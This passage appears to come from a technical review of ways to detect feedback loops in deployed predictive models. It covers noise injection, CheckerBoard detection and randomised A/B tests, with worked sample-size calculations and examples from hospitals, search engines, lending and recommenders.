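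This leaves a gap where the need is greatest, because an inaccurate sepsis score is also more dangerous than an inaccurate admission score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, the hospital has to use a worse model. Liley and Aslett co-wrote both papers, so the agreement between the papers is not independent support for holdout sets.

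The case for a holdout set is strongest when a hospital first introduces a model. Balcarcel and colleagues say there is little evidence that intensive-care models improve patients' outcomes. Until someone has shown that a score helps, withholding it may not harm patients, which is the usual defence of a medical trial. That could justify a holdout set even for a sepsis alert. Once doctors rely on a score, taking it away is much harder to defend.

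A possible alternative is to model what would happen to each patient under each treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour this approach, as do Balcarcel and colleagues. It avoids withholding anything, but analysts need to know which treatments patients received and why. Chislett and colleagues doubt that any part of the health system currently collects enough data for this.

### Records to keep

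Operators who can't withhold or randomise predictions can still record how people use them. For each case, they should keep:

- The prediction that the user saw and when they saw it. If chance decided whether they saw it, the record should include the probability. It should also distinguish a case with no prediction from one with a low score.
- Whether the user followed the prediction, and what they did instead if they did not.
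- The version of the model that produced the prediction, with the threshold in force at the time.

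## Randomised tests for feedback

Good records show which predictions people saw and what they did next, but not what would have happened if a prediction had been different. To find that out, an operator has to change some predictions on purpose. Operators also do this when they use holdout sets and exploration, mainly to get better data for training and evaluation. Three published methods do it to test whether a model influences the data it later receives.

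### Why correlation is not enough

A model's successive predictions for the same case are nearly always similar, whether or not there is a feedback loop. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that rates how "newsy" each result is, partly from its click rate. If the engine features newsy results more prominently, they get more clicks, and the model then rates them as even newsier. But a page about an election would probably keep a high score from one day to the next even without this loop.

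Suppose a page's score tomorrow is, on average, 0.8 times its score today. Lasting public interest might account for all of the 0.8, or it might account for 0.5 while the loop adds 0.3. Both explanations fit the records. The engine's operators could separate them by raising the published scores of a random half of the pages by 0.1 and lowering the others by 0.1. Without a loop, the two halves will have the same average score the next day, apart from chance. With a loop gain of 0.3, their averages will differ by 0.06. Public interest can't explain that difference, because it didn't affect which pages were raised.

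Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published any predictions. Occasionally switching the model off would measure this directly. In a large company, though, other software may depend on the model, and it may be unclear what that software should do without the model.

### Noise injection

Their alternative is to keep the model running and add a little noise:

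1. Compute each prediction as usual and draw a small random number for it, with an average of zero.
2. Publish the sum of the two, and store the prediction and the noise separately.
3. When the model next scores the same cases, regress the new predictions on the stored noise.

If the effect is linear, the slope of the regression estimates the loop gain:

estimated gain = covariance of next prediction and noise / variance of noise

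standard error = natural standard deviation / (noise standard deviation × √n)

The natural standard deviation is how much the next predictions vary for reasons other than the noise, and n is the number of cases. With a natural standard deviation of 0.5, noise of 0.1 and 50,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.022. A gain of 0.05 is a little over two standard errors, so a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would detect it only about 61 per cent of the time. To raise that to 80 per cent, the operator would need either about 78,000 cases or noise of 0.125.

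Much of the natural variation is predictable, because a page with a high score today will probably have a high score tomorrow. Wager and colleagues therefore subtract the expected next score before running the regression. If today's scores explain three quarters of the variance in tomorrow's, this halves the standard error, so the test needs only a quarter as many cases for the same precision.

A randomised test can detect a feedback loop even if the operator doesn't know how the loop works. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes a model that predicts whether a search has commercial intent, using the expected cost of an advertising click as an input. Another team starts using its predictions to fetch more advertisements for commercial searches. More advertisers then compete, so clicks cost more, and the higher cost raises the model's later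 predictions of commercial intent. Even if the model's owners have never heard of the other team's project, noise in their predictions would still show up in later ones.

The test works only if other teams get just the noisy predictions. If a team can read the originals, the test misses any feedback that runs through that team's system. Chamandy and colleagues also assume that feedback depends only on the latest published prediction, and that it adds the same amount whatever the model would otherwise have predicted. A team that averages four weeks of predictions before acting breaks the first assumption and also averages away much of the noise.

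A more serious limitation is that the method keeps the model's weights fixed, so it only measures feedback through the model's inputs. If the operator retrains the model between rounds, the noise from every case enters the same training set. About half of the noise pushes predictions up and half pushes them down, so its effect on the shared weights mostly cancels out. The regression could then detect almost no feedback even if the model is learning from its own outputs. The method would work better for a recommender that learns separate parameters for each item.

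### Feedback with a threshold

A linear regression can describe feedback badly when people or software act on a threshold. Suppose the advertising team fetches extra advertisements only for scores above 0, and that this adds 0.4 to the next score. The operator randomly raises or lowers each published score by 0.1. Five per cent of searches have scores within 0.1 of the threshold, and these are the only ones where the noise decides whether the team fetches extra advertisements. Across all searches, the next score is therefore 0.02 higher on average when the published score was raised than when it was lowered. Dividing by the 0.2 difference in published scores gives an estimated gain of 0.1. This estimate is too high for most searches, where small changes have no effect, and far too low for those near the threshold.

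Wager and colleagues therefore estimate a whole feedback function, f(y), which is how much publishing a prediction of y adds to the next one. They first fit the average next prediction at each level of today's prediction, which absorbs trends and other outside influences. For a case with prediction ŷ and noise ν, what remains should equal, apart from chance,

f(ŷ + ν) − the average of f(ŷ + noise) over all the noise the case could have drawn

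They then choose the curve for f that best fits these remainders. The curve can include a jump, but the analyst has to decide beforehand where to look for one. The equation contains only differences between values of f, so the method can't detect feedback that raises every prediction by the same amount.

### The search-engine pilot

Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that was part of a search engine. The company was about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems, which raised concerns about harmful loops. For the pilot, the team added artificial feedback to historical logs, so they could not have found a natural loop. For example, if a certain input was high and the published prediction was above zero, a rule raised that input by a random amount in the next period.

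The simulation used about 50,000 cases over five periods, with noise of 0.1. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the simulation's rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the prediction. In six further simulations, one of them without feedback, the method fitted the true curve accurately. These results are good evidence that the statistics work, but they don't show how common such loops are in search engines or whether a company would tolerate the noise.

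Chamandy and colleagues then used the estimated feedback to correct later predictions. They simulated a year of weekly predictions for 100,000 cases with a gain of 0.3. With noise of 0.1, early predictions were about as inaccurate as uncorrected ones, and the error then fell quickly but erratically. Noise of 0.7 worked best. Noise of 1.3 made early predictions poor without making later ones much steadier.

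For a weak loop, permanent correction can add more error than it removes. Noise of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the average squared error of the published predictions. If the predictions have an average square of 1, ignoring a gain of 0.05 adds only 0.0025 per round. Occasional short tests would make more sense than constant noise.

### CheckerBoard detection

Noise injection follows the same cases from one round to the next, whereas CheckerBoard detection (CB-PDD) looks for changes in which cases arrive. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues designed it for continuous streams of data, such as loan applications (*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, 2024). A lender that approves one kind of applicant may attract more of that kind, which Pagan and colleagues classify as a sampling loop.

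The method temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern:

1. Divide the range of one input, such as income, into regions. Predict "will repay" for every applicant in one region and "will default" for every applicant in the next.
2. After a set number of cases, called the trial length, swap the predictions. Keep swapping until the test ends.
3. In each trial, compare the first and last cases (100 of each by default) to see how the density of each class changed where the predictions were right and where they were wrong.
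4. Test whether these two sets of changes differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose applicants from the lower income band make up half of all applications. Their share rises to 56 per cent while the lender approves them, falls back while it refuses them, and rises again after the next swap. A recession might also change the mix of applicants, but its effect would be unlikely to reverse each time the lender swapped its predictions. But the swaps follow a timetable rather than happening at random, so an outside cycle with the same timing could be mistaken for feedback.

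In simulations with 100,000 cases, longer trials raised the detection rate at every strength of feedback, because the loop had more time to change the stream. The method was unlikely to detect weak feedback in short trials. But a longer trial also leaves more time for outside changes. Sudden shocks had little effect on detection until they came more often than the swaps, and then the detection rate fell sharply. Gradual change had little effect in the simulations, although Gower-Winter and colleagues describe how it could cause errors if a cluster of cases moved from one region to another during a trial.

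Across experiments by Gower-Winter and colleagues, the method detected a loop in 0 to 20 per cent of runs that had none. They consider this rate low, but their significance threshold of 0.01 should produce false detections only about 1 per cent of the time for each class. If the false detection rate is near 20 per cent, a positive result would be weak evidence unless a second test confirmed it.

Operators would naturally want to give most cases to their normal model and only a few to the test. This can make the test useless. The simulations paired it with a simple classifier that always predicted one class above zero and the other below:

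| Share of cases given to the classifier | Loops detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 71% | 2% |
| 99% | 2% |

The classifier's predictions soon pushed the stream into a stable state, leaving little change to detect. With a classifier that guessed at random, and so created no consistent feedback, the test could give up as many as 75 per cent of cases before its detection rate fell much. A company that first runs the test after years of using a model might therefore miss a loop because it has already pushed the data into a stable state.

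DDM, an ordinary drift detector that monitors the model's error, missed every loop because feedback can leave that error unchanged or even reduce it. ADWIN, another ordinary drift detector, looks for changes in the inputs. Paired with the simple classifier, it detected all but the weakest loops and did better than CheckerBoard, but it can't distinguish feedback loops from outside changes.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also added artificial feedback to real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for loan applications and water quality, except with the weakest feedback. It failed completely for credit-card fraud, where only 0.172 per cent of transactions were fraudulent. No real dataset with a known loop was available, so it is unclear how the simulated strengths compare with those in practice. With two classes and regular swaps, the method also gets about half of its predictions wrong.

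### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a simpler test, called outcome performativity A/B detection, for outcome performativity, where a prediction changes the outcome of the person it concerns. The operator tosses a coin for each case to decide which of two predictions to issue, waits for the outcomes, and compares them with a standard test such as chi-squared. Comparing patients whom an existing model rated high-risk with those it rated low-risk would not isolate the prediction's effect, because the high-risk patients were sicker to begin with.

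Since the test needs no trained model, an operator can run it while still collecting training data. Its sample size depends on α₀ and α₁, the shares of cases with the outcome under each prediction:

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Here N is the number of cases in each group, and 3.841 is the value that the chi-squared statistic must reach for significance at the 5 per cent level. For rates of 10 and 15 per cent, the fraction is 0.4375/0.005 = 87.5, so N is about 336.

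Gower-Winter and Krempl describe this as the minimum needed to detect the effect reliably, but they derive it by setting the expected result equal to the significance threshold. Chance will put the actual result below that threshold, and the test will miss the effect, about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the usual standard in medical trials, N has to be about 2.04 times as large. This factor is (1.96 + 0.84)²/1.96², where 1.96 is the number of standard errors needed for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin for 80 per cent power.

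| Outcome rates | Cases per group, about even odds | Cases per group, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 98 | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 336 | 690 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,200 | 14,750 |

Halving the difference that a test needs to detect roughly quadruples the number of cases required. A hospital with 1,000 patients in each group and a usual rate of 10 per cent could reliably detect a rise of about 4 percentage points. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that are too small to detect with a given budget "regions of indistinguishability". When a test finds no effect, the report should therefore state the smallest effect the test could have found.

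The test compares averages, so it can miss opposite effects that cancel out. If a high-risk warning saves some patients but leads doctors to give up on an equal number of others, the death rates in the two groups will be the same. Testing each type of patient separately would reveal this, but each type would need a full sample. Doctors may also react differently to coin-toss predictions than to a real model's. If half of the warnings are obviously wrong, doctors will soon ignore the warnings, and the test will understate the effect of a model they trust.

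Even a positive result establishes only one link of the loop, from the prediction to the outcome.

In simulations, the test found loops more consistently than an earlier method from Adam and colleagues, which checks whether a deployed model's true positive rate differs from its rate on historical data. The test also needed a tenth as many cases. The comparison is approximate because Gower-Winter and Krempl had to reconstruct the earlier method from a written description.

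### Clicks on a Japanese fashion site

For a test on real behaviour, Gower-Winter and Krempl used the Open Bandit Dataset from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN. For part of this dataset, the site had placed each recommended item at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated left and right as the two predictions and clicks as the outcome.

Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny, with a phi coefficient of 0.004, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The test detected it in only 52 per cent of random samples of 100,000 cases from the men's data. Clicks were also rare, at about 0.05 per cent of recommendations. When Gower-Winter and Krempl balanced the data by discarding most of the cases without a click, the test detected the effect in 23 per cent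 of samples of 1,000, compared with 5 per cent before balancing.

Recommenders use predictions to choose positions on a page, but a position is not really a prediction. The result is best read as a position effect, much weaker than the one the search-ranking experiment measured on Google. It does not show that ZOZOTOWN's recommender had a feedback loop.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Noise injection | CheckerBoard detection | Outcome performativity A/B detection |
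|---|---|---|---|
| Loop it can find | A prediction changes the same case's next prediction | Predictions change which cases arrive | A prediction changes the case's own outcome |
| Cost | Slightly less accurate predictions | About half of test predictions are wrong | Predictions in the test carry no information |
| Main assumptions | Only the latest published prediction matters, and its effect is additive | Outside changes do not keep time with the swaps | The effect is similar for everyone, and outcomes are recorded correctly |
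| Blind spots | Retraining that pools the noise; feedback that is equal for all cases | Loops that have already settled; very rare classes | Opposite effects that cancel; whether a later model learns from the outcomes |
| Evidence so far | Search logs with added feedback | Synthetic data, and real datasets with added feedback | The same, plus randomly placed shop recommendations |

Noise injection is the most practical choice for a model already in use, because the model's predictions remain useful during the test. The coin-toss test suits a project that has not yet deployed a model, if a wrong prediction does little harm. CheckerBoard detection is meant to detect a kind of loop that the other two can miss, but its false detections and cost make it hard to recommend until someone has tried it on a real system.

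### When one case affects another

All three methods become less reliable if changing one case's prediction affects other cases. This happens routinely in recommenders, because a model trained on everyone's clicks carries the effect of an experiment from one group of users to another.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of such a leak on a recommender with millions of users. The company had randomly assigned whole countries to either the old version or a new one that favoured newer content. Both versions learned from the same pool of data. Engagement with new content also rose in countries that kept the old version, and it rose more where users liked the same items as users in countries with the new version.

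This is some of the best field evidence of a natural loop passing through training data, from one group's clicks to another group's recommendations. It is still a correlation, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous. Countries with similar tastes might have turned to new content at the same time for some other reason. But that should have produced a similar correlation among the countries with the new version, where it was close to zero.

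A leak like this makes the two groups more alike, so a simple comparison can understate the new version's effect. The obvious remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data, but a version tested on 5 per cent of users would then learn from far less data than its rival and might perform worse for that reason alone. To avoid this, the operator can compare two small groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis.

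Training each version on separate data may not stop the versions from affecting each other. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that versions can also share inputs that summarise users' behaviour. Clicks from one group then change the other group's recommendations even if nobody retrains either model. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the training data pooled but weights each record by the estimated probability that it would have come from a given version. Those probabilities may be hard to estimate.

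Shared data can even make the worse version look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses a recommender that always shows the item with the best record so far. It can get stuck on a mediocre item when run alone, but in a test alongside a version that explores, it learns from that version's experiments without having to explore itself, and so appears better. The test still picks the better version if the worse one's fault is that it explores too much.

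Li and colleagues suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more users to check whether its lead depends on its rival's exploration. Suppose each has half of the users, and the apparent winner gets clicks on 6 per cent of recommendations while its rival gets them on 5 per cent, for an overall rate of 5.5 per cent. If giving the apparent winner 90 per cent of users lowers the overall rate to 5.2 per cent, its lead probably depended on the rival's exploration.

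### Loops that act on everyone at once

Some loops exist only at the level of a population. If a traffic app adds separate noise to each driver's forecast, some drivers will avoid a road and others will choose it, so the total traffic hardly changes. Noise injection would then show little feedback, even though the app's forecasts together determine where jams form.

*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) gives an example from economics. A small trial might find that a tuition subsidy persuades many more people to go to college. If every school leaver got the subsidy, the number of graduates would rise and the extra pay that graduates earn would fall, making college less attractive. Ignoring this change in pay can make the estimate of the subsidy's effect wrong by a factor of ten.

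The operator can randomise whole markets instead, but this leaves few independent cases. As Wager and Xu note, a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has an effective sample of at most 100 if it randomises by country. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across countries, a comparison of 50 countries with 50 others has a standard error of 2 points. The true difference would have to be about 5.6 points for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

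Randomising over time has a similar problem. Suppose an operator draws a random value each week, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and adds it to every prediction made that week. Even if the average prediction naturally varies by only 0.05 from week to week, a year of data gives an estimate of the feedback gain with a standard error of about 0.07. The test could reliably detect a gain of 0.2, but not one of 0.05. Effects that last longer than a week would make the results even less clear.

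Wager and Xu combine small random changes for each individual with a model of the market. A ride-hailing company, for example, could randomly pay each driver slightly more or less and measure how drivers respond while the total supply of rides stays about the same. It would then use the model to calculate how the response would change if everyone's pay rose and each driver had fewer passengers. The changes in pay can be very small, but the method works only if drivers affect one another through a few measurable quantities, such as total capacity, and the model describes that effect correctly.

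### Outcomes that take months

A randomised test can't finish until the outcomes are known. SPARRA, for example, predicts emergency admissions over the next year, so a randomised test of a score like it would have to run for at least a year after the last patient joined.

Stopping the test early can also require more borrowers. Suppose 10 per cent of borrowers default within two years under one prediction and 15 per cent under the other, and a third of those defaults happen in the first six months. The six-month rates are then 3.3 and 5 per cent, and the lender would need about 2,260 borrowers per group, instead of 690, for 80 per cent power. An early analysis could also mislead if the prediction affects when people default but not whether they do.

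Noise injection gives a result as soon as the model makes its next prediction, but it can miss slower effects. If a published score changes an input only after three months, a regression on last week's noise will not detect the effect. The operator would have to keep the noise from earlier rounds and test that as well.

### When random predictions would do harm

Fybish and Susnjak warn that randomised tests may be unethical or undesirable. In the palliative-care case, the test could kill people. Suppose 10 per cent of patients would die under ordinary care, a low-risk prediction changes nothing, and a high-risk prediction leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a tenth of the patients who would have lived, who then die. The death rates would be 10 per cent in the low-risk group and 19 per cent in the high-risk group. The coin-toss test would need 240 patients in each group to detect this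 difference with 80 per cent power, and about 22 of the patients randomly given a high-risk prediction would die because of the test.

Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that machine learning may be inappropriate when the effects are subtle and testing is too costly or unethical, unless another method can detect the effects. This warning is reasonable for decisions about life-saving treatment but too strict as a general rule. An effect too small to detect with the available cases can matter less than the model's benefits.

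Some operators can randomise in ways that do less harm. A hospital could add noise only to scores near the threshold for an alert, where doctors have the least reason to prefer one decision over the other. The result would then apply only to borderline patients. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that some organisations already add random noise to published predictions to protect people's privacy, and that researchers can also use this noise to identify the predictions' effects.

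They also show that randomising the decision that follows a prediction can be enough. Suppose a readmission score affects patients only by determining who gets a follow-up visit, and a hospital has 50 visits for 100 patients with the same score. The hospital could allocate the visits by lottery without giving anyone a false score or helping fewer patients. Comparing readmissions between the two halves would show how much the visits change the outcomes on which the next model trains.
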